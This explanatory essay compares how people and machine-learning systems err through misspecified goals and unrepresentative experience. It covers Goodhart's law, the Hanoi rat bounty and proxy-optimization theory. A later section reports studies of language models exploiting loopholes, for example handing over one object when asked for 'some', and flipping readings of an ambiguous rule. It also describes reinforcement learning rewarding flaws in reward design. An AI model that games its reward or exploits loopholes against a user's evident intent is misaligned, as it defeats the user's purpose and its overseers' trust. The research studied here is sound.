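# How human and machine learning go wrong in similar ways: misspecified goals and unrepresentative experience

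## The comparison and the terms it needs

Machine learning means building computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples or feedback instead of following rules written by a programmer. People also learn from examples and feedback, and psychologists have spent decades cataloguing the systematic mistakes they make in doing so. Some mistakes made by machine-learning systems look much like the human ones. For example, a face-recognition program may confuse people from a group that was rare in its training examples, as many people do with groups they have rarely met.

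Similar errors in a person and a program can have several explanations. Both may face the same problem and fail at it for the same reason. The program may have learned the error from records of human behaviour. Or the errors may be alike only in appearance. Which explanation is correct matters in practice, because a remedy that addresses a cause in people will work on machines only if they share that cause.

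### The parts of a learner

A learner, human or artificial, has an objective, which defines what counts as doing well; a set of experiences; and an inductive bias, which is its built-in preference among the rules that fit those experiences equally well. This simplifies the scheme that *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) applies to scientific research. In that scheme, a researcher starts from goals, collects data, restricts the candidate explanations to a manageable "hypothesis space", picks a measure of how poorly each one fits the data, and searches for the one that fits best. The researcher then evaluates and publishes the result, and errors can enter at every step.

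Machine learning lets one write the parts down. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, use the example of a program that advises a bank on loans. Each past application i supplies a list of features xᵢ, such as income and credit history, and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. The program needs a function f that turns features into a recommendation. Training is the search, within some set of functions Ω, for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

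L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The sum L, which practitioners call the loss, is the objective. The past applications are the experience, and the choice of Ω expresses the inductive bias. Every learner needs an inductive bias, because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of cases perfectly, and most of them only reproduce those cases and fail on new ones. If Ω is too large, the chosen function fits accidents in the data (overfitting). If Ω is too small, it contains no function close to the truth (underfitting). Settings such as how fast and how long the training runs also affect which function is chosen, so part of the inductive bias comes from the search.

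Students who want a good grade may learn superficially for the test. *Why we need biased AI* (2022), which takes the comparison from earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues, points out that this might be entirely sensible given their goal. But the grade only stands in for understanding. The loan program has a similar problem. Its yᵢ record what the bank did, so a program with zero loss would repeat every prejudiced refusal. A program meant to predict the bank's behaviour should do exactly that, as Hellström and colleagues note, but one meant to advise on who should get a loan should not. Grades and past decisions are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure. An objective that leaves out or distorts part of what somebody wanted is a misspecified goal.

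Experience misleads a learner when it differs from the situations the learner will later face. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of television viewers who overestimate the risk of flying because they see the aftermath of plane crashes but not the flights that land. Programs that recognise objects in photographs make similar errors. In some collections of training pictures, the object is always in the centre of the frame, and programs trained on them struggle with objects near the edge. Hellström and colleagues cite a comparison of six common collections in which average performance fell to less than half when programs were tested on pictures from a collection they had not been trained on. The mix of cases a learner learns from is called its training distribution.

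Inductive bias can mislead people when they use a rule of thumb that psychologists have studied at length, which is to guess that the larger of two cities is the one whose name they know. The rule often works, but it fails for a small town that happens to be in the news. Someone who weighed several clues might have done equally well on every earlier question and better on this one. A similar error can occur in a machine trained to detect snowmobiles from photographs that show them only in snow. "Contains snow" and "contains a snowmobile" fit those photographs equally well, and a detector that favours the snow rule will miss a snowmobile in a showroom. Engineers call such a rule a shortcut. More varied photographs would have ruled it out, so in this case the error comes from both the experience and the inductive bias.

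For people, the objective is the hardest part to identify. An engineer can print a program's loss function, but an observer has to infer a person's aims or read them off the rewards an institution gives. Psychologists who practise "rational analysis" explain behaviour as the best available solution given a presumed goal, and when the behaviour does not fit, one accepted response is to presume a different goal. Because the presumed goal can be changed, many human errors can be redescribed as success at a different goal.

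### How a language model learns

Many of the recent comparisons with human judgement concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the mistake smaller.

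The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 independent experts contributed, divides the process into stages. In pretraining, the network works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next piece of text from what comes before it. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives a score, called a reward, that is higher for desirable outputs. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer or come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct.

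The objective therefore changes during training. A model that repeats a popular misconception may be predicting human text well, and one that flatters its raters may be earning high reward.

### Four meanings of "bias"

Writers on this subject use the word "bias" for at least four things. In statistics, bias is the gap between the truth and what a method would predict on average over many samples. Variance is how much its predictions scatter from one sample to the next. A method that answers 7 whatever the data say has no variance at all and, unless the truth happens to be 7, a large bias. If one measures error by squaring it, the average error comes to

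bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is the part that no method could remove. A method can thus accept some bias and still come out ahead, provided that its variance falls by more.

Inductive bias is a learner's preference among the rules that fit its data. It is neither good nor bad in itself, but it can produce statistical bias. For example, a learner that considers only straight lines will be wrong on average when the true relationship is curved.

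A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of correct reasoning. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave several hundred people versions of a puzzle about a hit-and-run taxi. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. Asked for the chance that the cab was Blue, people typically answered 80%, ignoring how rare Blue cabs are. The correct answer is about 41% (0.12 / 0.29), because the witness would rightly call 12% of all cabs Blue (0.15 × 0.80) and wrongly call another 17% Blue (0.85 × 0.20).

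Social bias is the unfair treatment of people based on their group, where unfairness is judged by moral or legal standards. Journalists usually mean this when they call an algorithm biased. Hellström and colleagues observe that refusing loans to people with very low incomes is technically the same operation as refusing them by ethnicity, but society accepts or even requires the use of income and condemns the use of ethnicity.

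A program can be biased in one of these senses and not in another. A loan program may predict the bank's past decisions without statistical bias and still reproduce the bank's prejudices in full. Where the recorded outcomes are trustworthy, designers can reduce social bias by adding inductive bias. They do this by removing from Ω every function whose error rate differs between the groups and searching among the rest.

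Two research traditions disagree about the standard for judging how far a cognitive bias counts against a person. From the 1970s on, Tversky and Kahneman traced errors to heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore part of the available information, and measured the results against logic and probability theory. Herbert Simon had proposed in the 1950s that a theory of rationality should fit the information and computing power that organisms actually have. His best-known example is "satisficing", or taking the first option that is good enough. Gerd Gigerenzer, working in Simon's line, studies which environments a heuristic does well in, and in some it can beat more complex methods. Critics of Tversky and Kahneman have also shown how much wording can affect the results. In one puzzle, most people judge a woman named Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is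 impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Klaus Fiedler asked in 1988 which was more frequent, instead of more probable, the share making the error dropped from 77% to 27%. Kahneman and Tversky called the dispute with Gigerenzer terminological, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a real disagreement about what rationality requires.

### Three causes common to people and machines

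Rich and Gureckis (2019) argue in *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity* that machine-learning researchers should draw on this psychological literature to understand how their own systems become biased. They examine three broad causes: small and incomplete datasets, learning from the results of one's own decisions, and biased inference and evaluation.

The plane crashes and the centred photographs are cases of incomplete data. Learning from one's own decisions is harder to notice, because the learner's actions determine what it gets to see. Hellström and colleagues describe a program that predicts crime from arrests. Police make more arrests where more officers are present, so if the city sends officers wherever the program predicts crime, the new arrests will seem to confirm the prediction. A diner who never returns to a restaurant after one bad meal has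 a milder form of the same problem. Biased inference and evaluation concern what a learner does with evidence it already has. *Human cognitive biases present in Artificial Intelligence*, a review from psychology, cites studies in which software testers tended to design tests that would confirm that a program worked rather than tests that might break it.

Rich and Gureckis conclude that policymakers and the public should stop viewing machine systems as universal improvements on human decision makers, since the two share many limitations "for many of the same reasons". That seems right, but two of the causes they give are faults of experience, the third concerns inference and evaluation, and none concerns the objective. A learner with ample, representative experience and flawless inference would still go wrong if it pursued the wrong goal. Research on misspecified goals is largely a separate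 literature. Much of it is about proxy failure, in which a proxy diverges from its goal once someone uses it to select, reward or train. The two literatures overlap in places. Hullman and colleagues, for example, list among the faults of machine-learning data the reduction of "academic success" to a few proxies that favour certain groups.

### Shared cause, copying and resemblance

A human error and a machine error have a shared cause when both learners face the same learning problem and go wrong because of the same feature of that problem. Copying means that the machine learned the error from human behaviour recorded in text, labels or decisions. Surface resemblance means that the errors look alike but have unrelated causes.

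Resemblance alone is weak evidence that two errors share a mechanism, even within one species. People who read that an event has a small probability tend to give it too much weight in their choices. People who have watched the news overestimate the chance of a plane crash. Both errors put too much weight on something rare, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes them to different mechanisms, and the first error appears to vanish when people learn the odds by sampling. Experimenters can tell the two errors apart by changing the conditions and observing how each responds, and they can use the same test to compare a person's error with a program's.

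Face recognition is an unusually clear example of people and machines making the same error. People generally recognise faces of their own race better than others, a pattern called the other-race effect. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, found the same pattern in a network whose training faces were 87% white. When they retrained the network on only white faces, it identified white faces better, and when they used only Asian faces, it identified Asian faces better. With equal numbers of each, they found no reliable difference. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, trained 1,224 networks on white adult faces alone, using from a handful of pictures to many thousands. They scored each network by the probability that it would rate two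 pictures of one person as more alike than two pictures of different people, where guessing would score 0.5. The advantage for white over Asian faces was 0.016 with fewer than ten training pictures, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.175 with ten thousand or more.

The networks probably did not copy the effect from people, because their training labels recorded who was in each picture, not whom a human observer had confused with whom. They show that lopsided experience is enough to produce the effect in a machine, but whether it does so in people has to be tested in people. Heron-Delaney, Anzures and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy*, report that infants can tell apart faces of other races at six months and have typically lost the ability by nine months, but that exposure to such faces in between prevents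 the loss. Studies of people of Asian descent who grew up in European adoptive families found either no other-race effect or a reversed one. The same change in experience therefore removes the error in both kinds of learner, which is strong evidence for a shared cause. The match is not complete, though. According to *A critical period for faces* (2019), enough contact in childhood abolishes the human effect, while contact after about the age of twelve brings no improvement. Guy and colleagues gave each network a single fixed set of faces, so their experiment could not have detected whether the timing of exposure also matters for networks.

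Language models are a harder case because they learn from text that people wrote. *CogBias* (2026) states the copying hypothesis, which is that human writing is full of the results of heuristics and that a model learning its statistical patterns may acquire the reasoning shortcuts along with the language. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage of training gives rise to such biases. They took two pretrained models with different biases, post-trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, with and without first asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with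 the same instruction data.

This finding traces the bias mainly to pretraining, where the model learns from human text, so it fits the copying hypothesis but does not establish it. In pretraining, a model also has to generalise from a finite and uneven sample, which could produce a bias even without human examples to imitate. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) surveys research in the field and reports that behaviour often thought irrational in people can emerge in artificial agents from learning to maximise reward. Where the agents had no human behaviour to learn from, this points towards a shared cause. A direct test of copying would add or remove training passages in which people make a given error, and check whether the model's rate of that error rises and falls accordingly.

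## Why maximizing a stand-in for a goal can defeat the goal

Many proxies begin as good measures. Pupils who understand a subject usually score better on tests of it, but this relationship can break down once somebody starts to reward the score. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace the idea to the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he warned that a pattern found in data "will tend to collapse" once somebody tries to use it for control. The version now most often quoted, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 criticism of auditing in British universities.

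Neither sentence explains why the relationship should collapse. They also leave open whether pursuing the measure does harm or just does less good than people hoped.

### The Hanoi rat bounty

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how, in 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi who feared bubonic plague offered rat catchers a reward for every dead rat. Over the next months the number of corpses grew exponentially, but the population underground seemed no smaller. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials started paying for tails instead and opened the scheme to all residents at one cent a tail. Soon live rats without tails were running through the city, and some residents were breeding rats for their tails. When the officials ended the programme, people released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

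John and colleagues analyse such cases with four terms. The regulator is the part of a system that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others, which in Hanoi was the colonial government. The goal is the state the regulator tries to bring about, here fewer rats. The agents are whatever the regulator rewards or selects, here the residents, and the proxy is the output that determines the reward, here rat tails.

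Regulators can rarely do without a proxy. Hanoi's officials could not run a continuous census of rats, and even a perfect census would not have shown whom to pay. Regulators also cannot foresee every consequence of what the agents do. They have to choose between options, and to choose consistently they must rank them on a single scale, even if that scale combines many measurements.

According to John and colleagues, a pressure towards proxy failure arises whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some causes of the proxy are partly independent of the goal. In Hanoi, killing a rat and handing in its tail served both the proxy (tails) and the goal (fewer rats). Cutting off the tail and letting the rat go served only the proxy, while blocking a sewer pipe might have served only the goal. Because the bounty paid the same for a live rat's tail as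 for a dead one's, and nothing for a blocked pipe, people put their effort into whatever produced tails most easily. Breeding rats was worse than diverting effort, because it directly increased the number of rats.

The authors expect the pressure to grow with the stakes and with the system's complexity, although they call the link with complexity a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

### What holds the divergence back

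Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that agents cannot easily fake them. Others inflate but stay informative, because everyone's score rises and the ranking stays the same. A regulator may also face selection itself. If a company pays its sales staff for the number of calls they make, and they keep every call short, sales will suffer. Managers then have a reason to change the scheme, and a company that never does so may go bankrupt. John and colleagues contrast this with an apocryphal Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when it was paid by number and a single enormous nail when it was paid by weight. Customers could not correct the planners by refusing to buy.

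Regulators can also weaken the reward. Economists who model employment contracts find that pay should depend less on a measure the more easily employees can distort it, which helps explain why so many firms pay fixed wages. And agents may care about the goal themselves. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, simulated competing agents with some motivation of their own to serve the shared goal. That motivation limited the drift towards practices that served only the proxy, but competition could still prevent agents from pursuing the goal as they wished.

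### Why nobody has to cheat

The residents who bred rats knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues argue that selection can produce the same result without such knowledge. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats. In 1920, an observer counted 18 newborn opossums competing for 13 teats. Speed in reaching a teat works as a proxy for an infant's quality, and marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms. A weak infant that has put its growth into its forearms can therefore, without planning to, beat a healthier one that has developed evenly.

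A similar process can affect scientists. Braganza describes a model by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which universities favour researchers with many publications, who then pass their methods on to the next generation. Some methods raise output by sacrificing rigour. These methods take over under most plausible conditions, even though no scientist in the model changes methods in response to an incentive and all of them could be sincere.

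Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, including behaviour that earns it through a flaw in the reward's design. This selection is the most important part of the account for comparing people and machines, because it explains both cases and so can support the claim that they share a cause. An explanation that depended on cunning would fit the rat breeders but not most machines.

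### Objections from the commentaries

Several of the 20 commentaries published with the article dispute who decides what the goal is. The ecologist Peter Nonacs denies that the marsupial case is a failure. An infant that wins a teat but dies before breeding leaves no descendants, so selection should favour the best compromise between strong forearms and later survival, which is also what the mother needs. Nonacs makes the same point about peahens, which choose mates with large, bright tails even where such tails make the males less healthy. If a peahen's goal is to have many grandchildren, a mate with a showy tail is a good choice, because her sons will inherit it and attract mates. John and colleagues accept this perspective as valid but deny that there is one correct goal. A neighbouring population that never started favouring large tails would waste less energy and be fitter on average,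 so a tail that serves an individual's goal can still be a failure for the population.

Tuomas Pernu extends the point to addiction. The brain uses dopamine signals roughly as a proxy for the value of an action, and addictive drugs raise the signal directly. This is a failure in terms of the person's long-term aims, but the dopamine system is working as it should. Pernu proposes judging such cases from the perspective of the wider system. The authors reply that the wider system's goal is sometimes the wrong one to adopt, as when a company profits by getting its customers addicted. Jonathan Bartlett complains that the authors give no objective method for finding a system's purpose.

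These objections limit the theory without refuting it. As with the "rational analysis" of human behaviour, a failure can count as a success if we assume a different goal, so anyone claiming proxy failure needs to state the goal and whose it is. Colonial officials and the designers of AI systems can usually say what they wanted. In the animal cases, the researcher has to supply the goal, which makes the diagnosis weaker.

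Mihnea Moldoveanu, who studies management, instead attributes the problem to agents usually knowing more about their work than the regulator does. Suppose a salesperson earns a commission of 10% on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. They earn $400,000 on $4 million of sales spread evenly over a year, but $650,000 if they close all the deals in one quarter, even though the company sells nothing extra. John and colleagues agree that this gap in knowledge matters in many cases, but repeat that a proxy can fail even when agents are unsophisticated.

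The authors had reserved the term "proxy failure" for proxies that optimization makes worse. Several commentators also applied it to proxies that were poor from the start, so the authors' reply separates the two. The distinction matters in practice because relying more heavily on an incomplete measure may still bring the goal closer, but will tend to make matters worse if optimization is degrading the measure.

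### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects. The regressional effect can occur without other agents or any change in the world. If a proxy is the sum of true value and random noise, choosing the option with the highest proxy score favours options with lucky noise as well as those with high true value.

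Suppose an employer tests 100 applicants. Each applicant's true ability G and the test's error N are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), and the test score is

M = G + N

The scores have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, so the best applicant's score will average about 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Ability and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the top scorer's expected ability is about 1.77. An employer who takes the score at face value will expect about twice that. If the employer could see ability directly, they could choose an applicant whose ability averages about 2.51.

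But choosing the top scorer was still the right decision. The top scorer among 10 applicants would have had an expected ability of about 1.09, compared with about 2.29 for the top scorer among 1,000. Choosing from more applicants widens the gap between score and ability, but it also raises the expected ability of the person chosen. The regressional effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in this case it never makes optimization harmful. That result depends on the shape of the distributions. If the errors were occasionally enormous while abilities were not, the very highest scores would be almost entirely error, and choosing from more applicants could stop helping.

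Extremal effects occur when optimization moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose the true value of x units of something is x − x²/20. For x between 0 and 1, the second term is never more than 0.05, so somebody with data from that range could easily conclude that value equals x. Someone who acts on this and keeps increasing x will gain value until x reaches 10, then lose it, and at 20 the value is back to zero. Here the error comes from limited experience and an inductive bias towards straight lines, and optimization turns a negligible error into a large one. In other cases the process itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which varies with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer.

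In causal effects, the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between the stand-in and the goal. Someone may choose a site for windmills based on wind measurements, then build so many that they slow the wind down. A teacher who finds that pupils' scores on two tests are correlated may train general test-taking skills, which raises both scores but makes each a worse predictor of the other. In the crudest case, the teacher changes the grades.

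Adversarial effects come from other agents with their own goals. The rat bounty is one example, as is the similar and possibly legendary story of a reward for dead cobras in colonial India. Even without a reward, an agent may exploit a regulator's measure by arranging things so that whatever the regulator selects also serves the agent.

John and colleagues group the four effects differently. They treat regressional and extremal effects as errors of inference, in which a learner is wrong about an unchanging world, and causal and adversarial effects as problems of control, in which acting on the measure changes the world. They add that the distinction becomes less clear once a learner acts on its mistaken inference. Still, the four kinds call for different responses. More varied data can correct a straight line fitted to a curve, but Hanoi's officials could not have learned from any data gathered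 before 1902 what residents would do once rat tails were worth money.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when pursuing a proxy leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. It uses a mathematical model of an AI system whose designers cannot write down everything they care about. The model applies equally to a school or a government.

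The model describes the world as a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible value. Increasing any feature takes more resources, and resources are limited, so only some combinations are feasible. True value depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The main result is that if optimization settles on a feasible state that maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy will be at its minimum.

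Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but some feature it ignores is still above its minimum. Lowering that feature slightly would free resources without changing the proxy. Those resources could then be used to increase a feature the proxy does count, which would raise the proxy above its supposed maximum. This is a contradiction, so every feature the proxy ignores must be at its minimum when the proxy is at its maximum. The argument applies to any optimizer, whether or not it understands what it is giving up.

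The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates the result with two features, x and y. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can fall below 0, and the affordable states are those where

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Dividing resources equally between x and y gives the highest achievable true value. Then 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the true value is about 6.64. Maximizing x alone pushes y down to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 2ˣ = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

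What this means for the people involved depends on where they started. Suppose they begin at (3, 3), with a true value of 6, and raise x as far as they can before they start giving up y:

| Stage | x (the proxy) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| y cut to 2 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| y cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
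| y cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every stage, but true value rises at first and then falls well below its starting point, because each further gain in x requires giving up more y than the last. Cutting y from 2 to 0 raises x by only 0.25. If the same people begin at (2, 2), true value starts at 4, climbs to 6 as they raise x to 4, and then falls to the same 4.25. They end up slightly better off than they began, but they would have done much better to stop at x = 4.

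### When the loss outweighs the gain

Minimizing the features that the proxy omits is not always bad. Suppose true value is x + 2y, the proxy is y, and the budget is x + y ≤ 5. Putting the whole budget into y maximizes both the proxy and true value. A further condition has to rule out such cases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that mathematicians call compactness. For any level of value, the set of states that are within budget and at least that good must be closed and bounded, ignoring the features' lowest possible values. This means roughly that no feature can change without limit while the state stays within budget and good enough. They prove that, provided a neglected feature can fall far enough, the condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy would eventually push true value down to any given level.

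Neth objects to that proviso. The example above satisfies compactness, yet people who start at (2, 2) gain from pursuing the proxy, because y cannot fall below 0, which limits the damage. Meeting the condition means that optimization would be ruinous if the minimum were low enough, but it may still do no harm in a given case.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, though proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling the true value in the example to 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1, leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and maximizing x still leads to the same bad corner. But every feasible state now has a value above 0, however far a feature falls, so compactness fails.

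Neth offers two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that in every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, a stronger condition, requires that some unmentioned feature is above its minimum today, and that every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If this condition holds, maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. In the example, (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance because no state with y at 0 is worth more than 4.25. The starting point (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance.

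These conditions also require less from a theory of value. Minimal Balance requires only that the theory identify the best states, and Actual Balance requires only that it rank states from better to worse, while compactness depends on the numerical scale.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it stipulates that losing the neglected feature would be worse than the present. It is still useful because it turns a general worry into a question one can ask about a particular case. For example, a university department that rewards publications can ask whether any number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all. If none would, and the papers have some significance now, then maximizing the count will eventually do harm. The results are limited, however, because they concern the end point of optimization and, without further assumptions, don't show how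 soon the harm begins.

The size of the loss also determines how much effort a better measure is worth. In the example, the proxy's choice falls about 2.40 short of the best state, so learning the true value and maximizing it would be worthwhile if the effort used up less than that gain. Pursuing the proxy is about 1.75 worse than staying at (3, 3) but about 0.25 better than staying at (2, 2).

A proxy can also include every relevant feature but weigh them wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a very small error in weighting is enough to defeat the goal. An agent can stay at an intermediate step, which matters only as a means, or go on to the final goal. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a little reward for the intermediate step, so that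 staying there earns M/20 on average, an agent that maximizes its average reward will stay there. People who keep accumulating money long after they have any use for it show a similar pattern, though the cause may not be the same.

### Three remedies and their limits

Neth argues that decision theory does not remove the need for a good proxy. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms (for example, that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c), then their choices maximize some function, whether or not anyone has written it down. But the axioms guarantee only that preferences are consistent, and an AI system that maximized a disastrous proxy would obey them too. Asking the system to learn human preferences instead is no easier than constructing a good proxy.

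Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given compactness, optimization can reach the best state if the proxy always tracks the features to which true value is currently most and least sensitive, and all other features are held fixed. Neth points out that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps, but they may all omit the same thing. John and colleagues describe a further problem, the "proxy treadmill", which arises when agents respond to the measure. Agents exploit each new measure, so the regulator adds another, and the system becomes more elaborate without necessarily becoming more accurate.

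The most practical remedy is to stop when things get worse. In the worked example, people who started at (2, 2) and stopped when true value began to fall would finish at 6 instead of 4.25. Like Simon's satisficing, this gives up the search for a maximum. Neth considers it plausible for public policy, since people need only a rough sense of whether life is getting better or worse. But it can be hard to know when to stop, because the harm may appear late or in something that nobody monitors, and a decline may have another cause, such as a natural disaster. For an AI system, the remedy also assumes that the system will let people switch it off. Neth considers proxy failure especially relevant to AI because developers often optimize AI systems very hard, which makes failure more likely, and may deploy a system worldwide, which would make a failure more harmful than one person's mistake.

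## How people and AI systems exploit badly specified goals

The rat breeders of Hanoi understood the officials' goal and worked against it for the bounty. But a person or a program can also do well on a proxy and badly on the goal because of a misunderstanding. The remedies differ. Explaining the goal again may help someone who has misunderstood it, but it would have achieved nothing in Hanoi. People can also understand a goal at first and lose sight of it after working towards a measure of it for long enough. (A learner can even pick up the wrong goal from a correct reward, but that is a separate problem, which arises when its training cases fit more than one rule.)

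### Teachers who changed their pupils' answers

In 1996, Chicago's public schools attached serious consequences to a multiple-choice test. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading went on probation, and pupils in some grades needed a minimum score to move up. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched the city's test records from 1993 to 2000 for signs that teachers or administrators had altered answer sheets.

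Jacob and Levitt looked for classes that showed two signs of cheating together. The first was a sharp rise in scores one year followed by a fall the next, since pupils keep most of what they gain from good teaching but lose gains that came from someone else filling in their answers. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils who missed easy questions and got hard ones right. Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

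To help check the method, the school system gave more than 100 classes a second, closely supervised test in 2002. Scores in the suspected classes fell by an average of more than a year's worth of schooling. Scores in the comparison classes, some of which had also made large gains, hardly changed.

A teacher who erases a pupil's wrong answer and fills in the right one can see that the pupil does not know it, so the teacher probably hasn't misunderstood the goal. Other responses to the same policy are harder to classify. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that scores rose sharply on the high-stakes test but did not rise comparably on a state test without such consequences. Teachers also moved more pupils into special education and spent less time on subjects that did not count. Some of them may have believed that the city wanted them to drill pupils for the test.

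### Following the words of a request

Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, define exploiting a loophole as understanding what another person means but acting on a different interpretation. For example, an office worker asked to put "some paper" in the printer might add a single sheet, knowing that more was wanted. A worker who honestly thought "some" meant one sheet would be making a mistake.

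The psychologist Sophie Bridgers and colleagues (2025) wrote 36 stories of this kind, each with three endings, in which the person obeys, uses a loophole or refuses. People reliably told the three apart. They expected others to use loopholes mainly when their goals conflicted with those of the person asking and an open refusal would have bad consequences. A loophole lets a person avoid both the task and the penalty, but using one takes some skill, because the person has to work out what the other wants and notice that the words allow something else. Parents surveyed for an earlier study, *Loopholes*, reported that the behaviour was common and began at around age five or six.

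Murthy and colleagues gave people and language models similar stories. Like people, many of the models rated using a loophole as causing less trouble and upset than refusing, but they were poor at recognising which loopholes people would find funny. Only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, two early OpenAI models, could invent loopholes.

That study tested only how models judge loopholes. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested whether models use them. The researchers told models to keep as many of a certain object as possible but also to comply with a user, who then asked for "some" of them. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, 11 of the 14 models answered correctly every time. One of the 11, Llama-3.1-70B, still handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, including some when it had 10,000 to give.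 Many of the other models gave more.

A second experiment used an ambiguous tax rule with the form "A and B or C". For example, a client might pay 30% if they live in Texas and are married or have donated to charity, and 10% otherwise. An unmarried donor from New York pays 30% if the rule means "(Texas and married) or donated", but 10% if it means "Texas and (married or donated)". The researchers also swapped the two rates, so that a model that always read the rule the same way would get the better result only half the time. Some of the stronger models changed their reading to get the client the lower rate.

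Misunderstanding can't explain these results, at least in the models that predicted the user's intention correctly. But the experimenters created the conflict by giving the model a goal of its own, so it was also following an instruction. A shop assistant whose boss has said to give away as little as possible might be a closer human parallel than the lazy office worker. The models also seemed less sensitive to circumstances than people would be, though this is a guess, because Choi and colleagues did not run the same trials on people. They expected loopholes to be more common for sports cars than for paper clips, but the price made little difference.

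### Managers who lose sight of the strategy

Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers forget what a measure stands for and treat it as the strategy itself. In experiments reported in *Lost in Translation* (2012), Choi, Hecht and Tayler had participants play managers of a company with a stated strategy. Participants paid on a single measure of the strategy were more inclined to act as though that measure were the strategy than those paid on several. The same researchers found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that people who had helped choose the strategy were less prone to this error.

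The explanation they favour comes from Kahneman's later work on heuristics, in which people faced with a hard question unknowingly answer an easier one. For example, a manager trying to judge whether customers are loyal may instead answer what the survey score was. This differs from what the Chicago teachers did. A manager who chases a measure for the bonus may know exactly what is being lost, whereas surrogation implies that the manager would judge by the measure even when no bonus depended on it.

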